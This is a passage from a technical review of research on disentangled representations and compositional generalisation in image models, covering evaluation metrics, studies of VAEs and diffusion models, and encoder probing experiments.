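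The mixing does lower the DCI score. If the importances for each attribute add up to 1, the mixed variable has importance 1 for size and 1 for colour, so its row of P is (½, ½, 0, 0) and its Dⱼ is 1 − ½ = ½. It has half of the total importance, so D = ½ × ½ + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 0.75.

The table adds other codes for the same sixteen images. In each of the last two codes, at least one attribute can be predicted only from two variables together, and the calculation gives each variable half the credit.

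| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| One latent variable for each attribute | 1 | 1 |
| Size and colour packed into one four-valued variable | 1 | 0.75 |
| One variable for each attribute, plus a copy of size | 0.75 | 1 |
| Colour replaced by a bit for whether size and colour match | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Size and colour replaced by their sum and difference | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The MIG penalises copying, and the DCI score penalises mixing. A code can score highly on either and still have a serious fault. With the matching bit, for example, changing only the size variable also changes the colour, yet the code scores 0.75 on the MIG and 0.83 on DCI.

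### How much the method matters

Locatello and colleagues used these two scores and four others in the experiment that accompanied their theorem. They compared the beta-VAE with five other variants of the VAE. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence among the latent variables, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II pull the overall distribution of codes towards independence, and AnnealedVAE gradually lets more information through. They trained each of the six methods at six strengths of its penalty, with 50 random seeds, on seven image sets, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent variables.

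The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in models' scores, averaged over the metrics and image sets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting weights. A model with a poor penalty strength often outscored one with a good penalty strength because it had a luckier seed, and no method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues fixed the range of penalty strengths in advance. That range partly determines how much of the variance is due to method and how much to penalty strength, and some methods might have done better with other values.

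Variation between runs matters more because good runs are hard to identify without labels. Every disentanglement score in the study requires the true attributes of many images, and anyone who has those could use them in training. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error or the value of the VAE's objective, showed no clear relation to the scores.

Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the method and penalty on a labelled image set and reusing them elsewhere. They counted how often a model with the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected one:

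| | Same image set | Different image set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%. Good settings transferred well between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which are nearly identical datasets, but even then the method offers no way to tell a good seed from a bad one.

Part of the trouble may be that most of the penalties apply to codes drawn at random from the encoder's Gaussians, while researchers normally use the means of those Gaussians as the representation. As the penalty grew, the random codes generally became less correlated, as intended, but the means generally became more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly.

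Locatello and colleagues also tested the claim that disentangled codes reduce the number of labelled examples needed for later learning. For each model, they trained classifiers to recover the attributes from the code and divided the classifiers' accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Few of the models were well disentangled, so the result is little evidence of how a well-disentangled code would perform. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study with over 14,000 models and eight image sets, reached the same conclusions.

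### Correlated attributes

Independent attributes are convenient for a benchmark, but in most collections of images some attributes are correlated. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models to study the effects of such correlations. They first proved that, under some smoothness conditions, a model with independent latent variables cannot both match the distribution of correlated data and be disentangled.

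For example, suppose that size and colour match in 90% of the images, with small red and large blue objects making up 45% each, and small blue and large red ones 5% each. Independent variables for size and colour would produce each pairing 25% of the time. The matching bit from the table above is 1 for 90% of small objects and 90% of large ones, so it is independent of size, and using it in place of colour reproduces the frequencies exactly. The average log-probability per image is about 0.53 bits lower with the disentangled code, so training to fit the data favours the entangled one.

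In the experiments, Träuble and colleagues correlated one pair of attributes at a time. On 3D Shapes they paired object size c₁ with viewing angle c₂, using the distribution

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the two on the same scale and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They then trained the six methods from Locatello and colleagues' study and measured how hard it was to separate each pair of attributes in the code. At σ = 0.2, the entanglement score was 0.38 for size and angle, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. It fell to 0.26 at σ = 0.4 and to 0.13 at σ = 0.7, and was 0.08 without any correlation. The effect was smaller on dSprites, where orientation and horizontal position scored 0.17 at the strongest correlation and the other pairs 0.13.

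Typically, one latent variable followed the main trend, with size and angle rising together, and another followed departures from it. Scores averaged over all attributes did not reliably show this, because the other attributes were still well separated. Anyone who relies on a particular attribute therefore has reason to check it against each of the others.

Träuble and colleagues found two ways to reduce this entanglement. The first was to fit a linear regression from the two mixed variables to the two attributes, using labels for 100 images. This cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4, but a linear correction can fail for attributes without a natural order, such as shape. The second was to train on pairs of images that differ in one attribute, without labels for which one. This often produced a perfect DCI score, even though the attributes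 were still correlated across the pairs.

### Held-out combinations

Disentanglement scores describe how a model encodes the kinds of images it was trained on. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested whether models with better scores also do better on held-out combinations of features. They trained ordinary VAEs, beta-VAEs and FactorVAEs to reconstruct images with certain combinations left out, then gave the models the missing images.

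The easier test on dSprites divided each of the five attributes into three bins and held out one of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations, the one with small ellipses in one corner at certain rotations. The harder test held out every square in the right half of the picture, a sixth of the dataset (122,880 images). The training images still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

The two tests differ in how far an attribute has to change, which the distance measure used for the sixteen combinations ignores. That measure counts only how many attributes differ, so both tests are equally easy by it, since every held-out image differs from some training image in one attribute. In the easier test, the training images include ellipses that are only slightly larger than the held-out ones or rotated slightly further. In the harder test, the nearest training square can be half a picture away.

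Every model passed the easier test and failed the harder one, whatever its disentanglement score. Given a square on the right, the less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. On 3D Shapes, the models could not redraw the pill-shaped object in half of the hues, although they had seen those hues on other objects.

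None of these models was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder that took the true attribute values as input. It failed the harder test too. Its numerical error was lower than the other models', but it still produced the wrong shape.

The next task requires the network to represent the attributes separately. The network received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. The table gives the reconstruction error as a negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. For the last row, the network was trained only on the left half of the picture and tested only on the right half.

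| What was held out | DCI-based score | Error on training images | Error on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of bins | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A whole range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Half of the horizontal positions | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

In 2022, *Lost in Latent Space*, by Montero, Bowers and colleagues, showed that the encoder failed as well as the decoder. On the same task, the codes typically had alignment scores above 0.95, but the encoder placed held-out images of squares on the right near the codes of combinations from training. An encoder trained to output the true attribute values directly made similar mistakes.

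The models in the same study did redraw 3D Shapes rooms well when floor hue and wall hue appeared in unseen pairings, because those two attributes affect different pixels. A network can learn the floor pixels and the wall pixels separately, without learning how two attributes jointly determine a pixel, as shape and position do, or shape and colour.

Floor hue and wall hue also pass the earlier pixel test for additivity, as do colour and border when the border is drawn outside the shape's edge. The other five pairs among size, colour, shape and border fail the test, so they should be hard for these models if whole ranges of their combinations are missing from training.

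One result from Träuble and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation. Their most disentangled model for correlated 3D Shapes images redrew large objects at small viewing angles, a pairing that never occurred in training, although size and angle affect the same pixels. The codes for the new images extended the grid formed by the training images. They report that codes also extended sensibly to unseen combinations when object colour was correlated with size or angle. This evidence is qualitative, and none of the correlated pairs included shape, where Montero and colleagues found the largest errors.

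### Values outside the training range

Holding out half of the positions is a different kind of test, because the missing values never appear in any combination during training. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) compared such tests with tests on held-out combinations on a larger scale in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches on four image sets, including dSprites and 3D Shapes. Some approaches learned disentangled codes with little or no supervision, others learned from labelled attributes, and others started from networks already trained on large collections of photographs.

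Schott and colleagues had each model report the attributes of an image and scored the answers with R². In the composition test, a model might train on small hearts and large squares, then be tested on large hearts and small squares. The training data for the interpolation test had gaps within an attribute's range, while the data for the extrapolation test left out one end of the range, such as all the large objects.

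None of the 17 approaches solved the problem, and performance dropped further on more realistic images. When an attribute's value lay outside the training range, the models usually predicted a value inside it, such as medium for a large object. Their predictions for the other attributes remained fairly accurate as long as only one attribute was out of range.

This last result is evidence of some separation between attributes, since an unfamiliar size did not disrupt the reports of shape or colour. It also means that the average score over all attributes can be high even when the attribute being tested is wrong. Extrapolation is harder than recombination. A network that has learned "small" and "medium" well has seen no example of "large", so failing here does not show that its code is entangled.

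### What disentangled codes are good for

Supporters of disentanglement value it partly for control and interpretation. If colour has its own latent variable, a user can recolour an object by changing one number, and anyone inspecting the model knows what that number means. Träuble and colleagues add fairness, because it is harder to ignore an attribute when making a decision if the variables mix it with another. In their experiments, a measure of unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation. Training on pairs of images greatly reduced this measure, sometimes to zero.

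Montero and colleagues accept that disentangled codes are easier to interpret and can make some later tasks easier to learn, but they dispute that such codes are enough for generalisation. Earlier studies had reported successes, such as a model by Higgins and colleagues that drew a room with white walls, a pink floor and a blue ceiling without having seen that combination. Montero and colleagues replied that it was unclear how much had been left out of training, so the test may have been easy. Their later finding suggests that the model may have succeeded because walls, floor and ceiling occupy separate pixels.

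*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined why decoders can fail to generalise even when their inputs are disentangled. The study trained networks to draw a blurred dot at a given position, with the horizontal and vertical coordinates supplied in separate units. Training left out every position in a central square but included every horizontal and every vertical coordinate. Given a position in that square, the networks drew several dots, combining training images that shared one of the two coordinates. The coordinates became steadily more mixed from layer to layer towards the output.

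Two changes made the networks succeed. One was an architecture that turns each coordinate into its own picture-sized pattern, with a penalty that keeps the pattern simple. The other was adding training images of vertical and horizontal stripes, each of which shows a single coordinate. For pictures N pixels wide, the number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as N³ with dots alone but only as N with stripes included.

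Liang and colleagues present this as a toy problem, and it may be hard to extend to the attributes in this report. A stripe can show a horizontal position without a vertical one, but any picture of a square also shows its size.

Another approach gives each object its own group of latent variables. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested one such model, Slot Attention, on pairings held out of training. In 3D Shapes these paired the pill shape with colours, and in dSprites they paired the heart with rotations. The model still had difficulty with familiar shapes at new rotations.

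Newer and larger networks also often fail on combinations of attributes they were not trained on. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) trained more than 3,600 models and held out combinations of two attributes at a time. On dSprites, nearly every network without separate parts for separate attributes scored exactly 0% on the held-out combinations, with ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 among the few exceptions. Random guessing would get a few right, so a score of zero suggests that the networks systematically gave answers they had learned from other combinations. The paper suggests that this happens because the networks have enough capacity to memorise whole combinations and so do not need to learn the attributes separately.

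*From Core to Detail* (2026) uses flows, networks that convert an image into a code of the same size and back without loss, and sorts the code's coordinates by how much they vary. On dSprites, the variation dropped sharply after the fifth coordinate in all four runs at one setting, matching the dataset's five attributes. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, showed no such drop. Finding the right number of attributes without labels is progress, but the five coordinates could still be mixtures of the attributes, and four runs are few compared with the 50 seeds that Locatello and colleagues used for each setting.

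## Image generators trained on chosen attribute combinations

The models in disentanglement benchmarks mostly have to find the attributes in unlabelled images. A conditional image generator is given the attribute values of every training image, but it still has to learn how each value changes the picture, and it may not learn to apply "blue" to a small circle in the same way as to a large one. Researchers can test this by training the generator on a few combinations of attributes and having it generate the others.

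Most of these experiments use a conditional diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise. In training, a program takes an image, picks a noise level t at random and mixes in Gaussian noise ε, which gives a noisy image x_t. The network receives x_t, t and a list V of attribute values, and it predicts the noise. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

L = E[‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, V)‖²]

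To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of a few hundred steps. V stays fixed throughout and serves the same purpose as the text prompt in a commercial image generator.

### Which combinations come first

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models on 5,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training images showed the large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one attribute. Of the other four combinations, three differ from the nearest trained combination in one attribute, and the small blue triangle differs in two. Okawa and colleagues call this number the "concept distance" and the diagram that joins neighbouring combinations a "concept graph".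 After every epoch (one pass through the training images), they generated 50 images for each combination and used three probes to identify the shape, colour and size.

The model learned the training combinations first, then those at distance 1, then the small blue triangle at distance 2. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth epoch, but the objects were nearly all red until about the tenth. Blue appeared at distance 1 around the twentieth epoch and at distance 2 around the fortieth. When background colour was added as a fourth attribute, the model again learned the combinations in order of distance, from 1 to 2 to 3.

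Okawa and colleagues link the late appearance of blue to its rarity, since three of the four training combinations are red. But three are also large and three are circles. If the four combinations are equally frequent, small objects and triangles are as rare as blue ones, so rarity can't fully explain why colour came last.

The same order appeared less clearly in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. Okawa and colleagues used 15,000 faces that varied in gender, smiling and hair colour. One combination at distance 1 reached high accuracy before the training combinations did, which they attributed to the imbalance between men and women in the data. Their probes for the three attributes were correct on 96%, 86% and 95% of real faces. If the probes' errors are independent, even perfect generated images would score only about 78% on all three attributes together.

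### Why joint accuracy rises suddenly

An image counts as correct only if every attribute is right. When errors on different attributes are independent, joint accuracy is the product of the single accuracies, and it stays low until all of them are high:

| Accuracy on each attribute | Joint accuracy, two attributes | Joint accuracy, four attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
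| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

With four attributes, raising accuracy on each from 0.80 to 0.95 roughly doubles joint accuracy, which is the product of the four. Okawa and colleagues call this effect multiplicative emergence and suggest that it partly explains why large models sometimes seem to acquire an ability suddenly. In their experiment, the average of the three single-attribute accuracies for the small blue triangle rose smoothly, while their product rose abruptly.

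They also give a toy model. Suppose a network needs n separate abilities and has a fixed chance p of acquiring each missing one at every training step. After t steps, the probability that it has all of them is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01, one ability takes 230 steps to reach a probability of 0.9, two take 296, four take 364 and eight take 432. Each doubling of the number of abilities adds about 67 steps, so the required training time grows logarithmically.

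The product rule holds only if errors are independent. If each of four attributes is right in 80% of images, all four could be right together in anywhere from 20% of images (if the errors never overlap) to 80% (if they always do). Multiplication also does not explain all of the jump in the experiment. Accuracy on colour, the slowest attribute to improve, stayed low until late in training and then climbed, and the product largely followed it.

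### Training sets that mislead the generator

Okawa and colleagues also tried a training set that contains every value: the large red circle, the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small blue triangle. The only small object is also blue and triangular, so the images don't show which of these properties "small" refers to. When asked for a small circle of either colour, the model drew small triangles instead.

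Further training on an extra combination didn't repair the fault. After training on the large blue triangle, the model still generated triangles when asked for small circles. Training on one of the missing small circles overwrote some of what the model had learned about other combinations.

Distance from the training set doesn't fully predict these failures. Okawa and colleagues mirrored both the misleading and the standard training sets in two ways, so that other combinations took the places of the original four in each. Mirroring leaves every distance unchanged, yet one mirrored version of the misleading set worked, and one of the standard set failed, again with triangles where circles should have been.

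The number of training images also matters, and its effect differs by attribute. In one test, Okawa and colleagues varied the number of large blue circles from 0 to 300, and about ten were enough for the model to start changing colours. In another, they varied the number of large red triangles, and the model learned to change shapes only above a clear threshold. They suggest that developers who filter harmful images out of training data might not need to remove every one. Relying on this would be risky, because the threshold depends on the attribute and nobody can know it in advance.

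### Concept signal

Park and colleagues asked why a generator learns one attribute before another. They define the concept signal of attribute i as σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|, which measures how fast the image changes as that attribute changes. For an attribute with two values, the squared difference between the two images is a convenient substitute, because the training loss also sums squared errors over pixels.

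The example is a circle of radius 8 pixels on a black background, with each pixel's red, green and blue brightness between 0 and 1. Changing a pixel from pure red (1, 0, 0) to pure blue (0, 0, 1) gives a squared difference of 2, while changing it from red to black gives 1 and from red to white gives 2. The border is a one-pixel line just inside the circle's edge. It is white because a black border would make the circle look smaller. The last column repeats the calculations with the colours that Park and colleagues give as an example of a weak colour signal, (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) for red and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for blue.

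| Change to the red circle | Pixels affected | Pure colours | Weak colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour it blue | 201.1 | 402.1 | 16.1 |
| Shrink it to radius 5 | 122.5 | 122.5 | 83.3 |
| Add a white border | 47.1 | 94.2 | 41.5 |
| Replace it with a square of equal area | 36.4 | 36.4 | 24.8 |

Colour has by far the strongest signal when the colours are pure and the weakest when they are weak. Drawing the white line just outside the edge would raise the border's figure to 160 in the pure-colour column, ahead of size. The rankings therefore depend on the particular drawings used, and a designer can change them.

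Park and colleagues varied the contrast between red and blue and, separately, the gap between large and small. They counted the training steps until 80% of the images requested as small blue circles had the right colour or size, whichever was being varied. The model learned both attributes faster when the difference was larger.

Even so, a table like the one above is only a rough guide to the order of learning. It leaves out how often each value occurs and how much the shades of "red" or the radii of "large" vary. The object's position also changes from image to image, so the network can't learn a border as a fixed set of pixels. The loss also averages over noise levels, and heavy noise hides a thin line or the corners of a square but leaves the average colour of a large disc detectable. The pure-colour column would put colour first, but it came last in Okawa and colleagues' experiment, which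 used other shades and sizes.

### Imitation, then a turn

For their main experiment, Park and colleagues trained an image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles and asked it for small blue ones. At each stage of training, they plotted the generated images' accuracy on colour against their accuracy on size. If the network learned both attributes at the same rate, the points would move in a straight line towards the corner where both are right.

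The actual paths first headed towards a training combination, then turned sharply towards the correct corner. When asked for small blue circles, the network at first produced small red ones if size had the stronger signal and large blue ones if colour did. In both cases it imitated the training combination that got the stronger attribute right. Park and colleagues call this early phase "concept memorization", and it lasted longer when the two signals were very unequal. Anyone who stopped training during this phase would conclude that the network could only copy training combinations.

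They describe the path with a moving target. If z̃ is the imitated combination, ẑ the requested one and t̂ the time of the turn, the target at time t is

d(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) / (1 + e^−(t − t̂))

It starts near z̃ and moves to ẑ. The simulated paths resemble the real ones, but the formula can't explain the imitated combination or the time of the turn, because it takes both as inputs.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) offer a more explanatory theory in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*. They replace the image generator with a network that only has to copy its input, a point drawn from one of several clusters. Each cluster represents one combination of attributes used in training. The test point combines changes that occur only separately in training.

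A simple calculation of this kind produces both the imitation and the turn. Let the input have one coordinate for size and one for colour, and let the network multiply each by a strength w that starts near 0 and should reach 1. In a network with two layers, w is a product of two weights, and for equal weights gradient descent (the usual training procedure) gives

dw/dt = r × w × (1 − w)

where r grows with the square of the distance between the attribute's two values. Suppose the sizes are twice as far apart as the colours, so that r is 4 for size and 1 for colour, and let both strengths start at 0.01. At time 2, the strengths are 0.97 for size and 0.07 for colour, so a request for "small, blue" comes out as small and almost entirely red. By time 8 the colour strength has also reached 0.97.

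With a single layer, the equation is dw/dt = r × (1 − w), and the turn is much gentler. At time 0.5 the strengths are already 0.87 and 0.40. The extra layer causes the sharp turn in this toy case because it makes learning slow while a strength is still small. Yang and colleagues also found in their analysis that error on a held-out combination need not fall steadily early in training, and they checked the theory's new predictions on a diffusion model.

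### Does over-prompting reveal an ability or supply it?

Park and colleagues go further and argue that, at the turn, the network can already combine the attributes, although ordinary requests don't yet produce the right image. They call this a hidden capability. To support the claim, they tried other ways of getting small blue circles from networks saved at different points in training.

One method was over-prompting, which asks for a stronger colour than the training images contained. Where the ordinary request for blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), they also tried four more extreme values, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and reported the best result of the five. The other method changed the network's internal code h for the request:

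h′ = h + α × h_blue − β × h_large

Here h_blue and h_large are the parts of the code that point in the "blue" and "large" directions. The experiment used four settings for α and four for β.

In five training runs with different random seeds, both methods began to work at around 6,000 steps. Ordinary requests began to work at about 8,000 steps in some runs and had still not worked in others when training ended at 20,000 steps.

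Incomplete labels widened the gap between ordinary requests and over-prompting. Park and colleagues trained on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and deleted the word "red" from some of the labels for red triangles. As they deleted it from more labels, requests for blue triangles produced purple triangles and then red ones. With half of the labels incomplete, ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while over-prompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000.

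The experimenters may have supplied part of the answer, because they knew which attribute was wrong, pushed in that direction and kept the best of several attempts. Also, under their definition, a model has a capability if any method gets it to produce the right image, so success by over-prompting counts automatically.

The best evidence against this objection is the timing. The same search found nothing in earlier versions of the same networks. If strong prompts alone could force a network to produce a small blue circle, they should have worked before 6,000 steps as well. Two different interventions also started to work at about the same point in all five runs, which suggests that something in the network had changed.

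But that change could have been gradual. Suppose the network applies only a fraction g of the requested colour change to small circles, and the probe classifies the result as blue once it is more than halfway from red to blue, a change of 0.1 in each of the red and blue channels. An ordinary request changes each channel by 0.2, so it succeeds when g exceeds 0.5. The most extreme request changes each by 0.55, so it succeeds when g exceeds 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. Over-prompting would then work earlier in training than ordinary prompting, even if g rose smoothly.

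Park and colleagues have some evidence against a smooth rise. They tried classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the difference between the noise predicted with the request and without it. They argue that stronger guidance should blur the turn if the ability grew gradually, but the turn stayed sharp. Measuring the shade of the circles at each step would be a more direct check than using a probe that sorts them into two classes.

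They also took the request encoder from the fully trained network and inserted it into versions from earlier in training. In some runs but not others, this worked at about the same point in training as the other methods. The result fits the idea that the drawing part of the network was ready before the encoder. But it is weaker evidence that the earlier network had the whole ability, because the inserted encoder had been trained for longer.

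Two tests on CelebA gave mixed results. In one, the model still mostly drew women without hats after 2 million training steps when given ordinary requests for women with hats, though changing its internal representation could produce the hats from about 500,000 steps. In the other, the main text says the model learned to draw smiling women, which it had not seen in training, but an appendix says it had not fully done so after 2 million steps.

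The experiments therefore give good evidence that a model can have an ability even when an ordinary request fails to produce it. They give weaker evidence that abilities appear suddenly, because how sudden the change looks depends on how the ability is measured.

### Continuous and discrete training objectives

Diffusion models predict continuous quantities. Some other image generators convert a picture into a grid of tokens, each chosen from a fixed codebook, and learn to predict missing tokens. The usual loss for this task depends only on the probability of the correct token, so giving probability to a similar token doesn't reduce the loss. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* tests whether the choice between continuous and discrete prediction affects how well models generate held-out combinations, using Shapes2D, the image set in which four of the eight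 combinations are used for training.

The comparison starts from two models that differ in several ways and changes those features one at a time:

| Model | Predicts hidden parts of the image | Training objective | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | no | remove noise | continuous |
| MAR | yes | remove noise | continuous |
| GIVT | yes | fit a mixture of Gaussians | continuous |
| MaskGIT | yes | choose the correct token | discrete |

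DiT did well on held-out combinations, and MaskGIT did much worse, especially at distance 2. MAR also did well, even though it hides parts of the image as MaskGIT does, so the hiding wasn't the cause. GIVT did nearly as well as MAR without a diffusion loss, so that loss wasn't essential. The large drop came between GIVT and MaskGIT, where the output changes from continuous to discrete.

DiT reached similar accuracy with a codebook-based image compressor and a continuous one, so using a codebook did not by itself limit final accuracy. The model improved gradually with the continuous compressor and more abruptly with the codebook. The suddenness that Okawa and colleagues observed may therefore depend on how a model encodes its images as well as on the task.

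The study treats a model's input and objective as one choice because each objective works only with its own kind of data. Its results therefore can't show which matters more. An added loss gives some independent evidence that a continuous objective helps. When the researchers also trained MaskGIT to predict its own continuous internal codes for hidden parts of the image, accuracy on held-out combinations improved, though not to the level of the continuous models. Fewer of the network's internal components then responded to several attributes at once.

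DiT generalised most reliably when its labels gave exact values, such as the precise hue and size. Two-valued labels made the results less stable. Randomly omitting each attribute's value 10% of the time usually led to failures, even though the test requests were complete. With three attributes, about 27% of the training labels were then missing at least one value. Combining two-valued labels with random omission gave the worst results. Okawa and colleagues' model did reach the held-out combinations with two-valued labels, so exact values aren't necessary.

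Two further tests used material other than drawn shapes. In the first, video models were trained on driving footage that lacked left and right turns at one time of day, then had to continue such scenes from earlier frames. The continuous version matched the intended combination more often than the discrete one, by 161% and 207% in relative terms, but its absolute accuracy was modest. In the second, the language model Llama 3.2 learned two rules for card arithmetic separately and then had to apply both. It solved 12.33% of the problems when it reasoned in continuous internal codes and 4.87% when it reasoned in words. This result is only suggestive, because it compares reasoning formats rather than training objectives.

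### How many combinations a generator needs

Because these designs have only two values per attribute, they can't test sizes between or beyond the ones in training, and they allow little variation in how many combinations the model sees. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limitations with a set of controlled experiments called the Visual Generative Lab. Simple image-processing rules measure the results, so the scores don't depend on a trained probe.

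For size, the model trained on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. A generated circle counted as correct if the area it shared with the right circle was at least 90% of the total area the two covered, which allows an error of about 5% in the radius. The model drew 96.8% of unseen sizes within the training range correctly, but 51.5% of sizes outside it. The table gives averages for all four numerical attributes, over ten training runs for rotation and three for each of the others.

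| Attribute | Training range | Unseen values inside the range | Values outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of objects | 2 to 7 | none exist | 52.5% |

The averages outside the range depend on how far the test goes. This one ended at radius 30. Every size model succeeded up to radius 24 and failed from 27 upwards, so stopping at 24 would have given a much higher average. Results also varied between runs. For rotation, all ten runs were perfect inside the range, but their accuracy outside it varied from 32% to 100%. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference.

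The form of the request mattered much more. In one run, Sethi and colleagues replaced the number for the radius with a CLIP text embedding of a sentence stating the radius. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 13.3% on intermediate sizes and to zero on sizes outside the range. The text embeddings may not place 12.5 between 12 and 13, as the numbers do.

The experiment on held-out combinations crossed shapes with colours and varied the coverage, meaning the share of combinations that appeared in training. Each model was trained on about 15,000 images, regardless of how many combinations they covered. A generated image counted as correct only if both its shape and its colour were right.

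| Shapes × colours | Coverage | Training combinations per shape (average) | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 25% | 2 | 38.4% |
| 4 × 8 | 50% | 4 | 89.6% |
| 4 × 8 | 75% | 6 | 100% |
| 4 × 16 | 25% | 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 × 8 | 25% | 2 | 42.0% |
| 8 × 16 | 25% | 4 | 100% (one run) |

In the 4 × 8 design, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 100% even though each combination had fewer images. But the 38.4% is unreliable because its standard deviation over three runs was also 38.4 points. At 25% coverage, accuracy ranged from 38.4% to 100%, so the coverage percentage didn't determine accuracy by itself. Sethi and colleagues found that the number of training combinations per shape predicted accuracy slightly better. Every design with six or more combinations per shape reached 100%.

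Okawa and colleagues' standard training set has only two combinations per shape, and their model still learned the rest, so six isn't a general minimum. In that set each attribute changes on its own from a shared base, whereas Sethi and colleagues chose combinations at random, which may make the attributes harder to separate.

Some pairs of attributes were harder than others. With 25% coverage of position and colour, the model got both right in held-out combinations at least 97% of the time. With the same coverage of position and shape, it drew the right shape only 12.9% of the time, though this rose to 100% at 75% coverage. Size and shape were still difficult at 75% coverage, where the model got size right 72.3% of the time. The same radius setting produces different outlines and areas for a circle, a square and a triangle, so the model can't simply transfer what it learned about one shape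 to another.

Sethi and colleagues also tested whether an impossible request for one attribute spoils the others. They trained one model on size, position, shape and colour together, then requested a size or position outside the training range:

| Attribute outside the range | Size correct | Position correct | Shape correct | Colour correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
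| size | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| position | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |

An unfamiliar size left the other attributes intact, as one would expect if the network handles the attributes separately. An unfamiliar position, however, lowered the score for shape, mainly because the object in most of those images was malformed and matched none of the shapes. Few images showed a well-formed shape of the wrong kind. Two models without colour showed the same pattern, although the damage to shape was smaller in one of them.

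The final experiment tested eight pretrained text-to-image models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 klein (2026), with comparable requests for red circles of a given number, position or size, or for an arrow pointing in a given direction. FLUX.2 klein did best on three of the four tasks, scoring 89.4% on position, 74.4% on direction and 58.0% on number. No model did better than chance on size. When the requested diameter increased by 100 pixels, the diameter drawn increased by only 1 to 8 pixels on average.

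These models' training data are unknown, so their failures can't be classed as interpolation, extrapolation or recombination. The requests were also made in words, which had worked badly for size even in the controlled experiment. The models may therefore be able to draw circles of many sizes but not to connect a size stated in a prompt to the size on the canvas.

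## Classifiers and encoders tested on unseen combinations

An image generator draws a picture from attribute values, and a classifier does the reverse. A classifier can reach high accuracy on the training combinations without having separate, reusable parts for colour and shape, since a lookup table could do the same. Researchers have looked for such parts mainly in the encoder, which turns each image into an embedding. They fit small classifiers to the embeddings and compare the results on seen and unseen combinations.

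### Tests based on Fodor's theory of concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that concepts must meet five conditions: they apply to things in the world, people share them, people learn many of them, they form parts of thoughts and larger concepts, and they act as causes in thinking. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned these conditions into four tests, leaving out learning because few people doubt that networks learn.

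Lovering and Pavlick's images show groups of shapes that vary in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and stroke (clean or fuzzy edges). Each of the 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations is a class with a nonsense name, such as "dax" for a horizontal group of ovals with clean edges. They used 1,000 training images per class and five encoders. Three encoders were pretrained on large collections of photographs, and two were trained only on the new images. On each encoder's embeddings, they fitted a linear classifier to predict the class name and linear probes to detect the layout, shape and stroke.

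The grounding test checks whether a classifier uses the right visual differences to name an image. Lovering and Pavlick drew the same scene in all 18 versions, keeping the positions and sizes of the shapes fixed. The classifiers named about 98% of the images correctly, but accuracy fell when colour also predicted the class in training.

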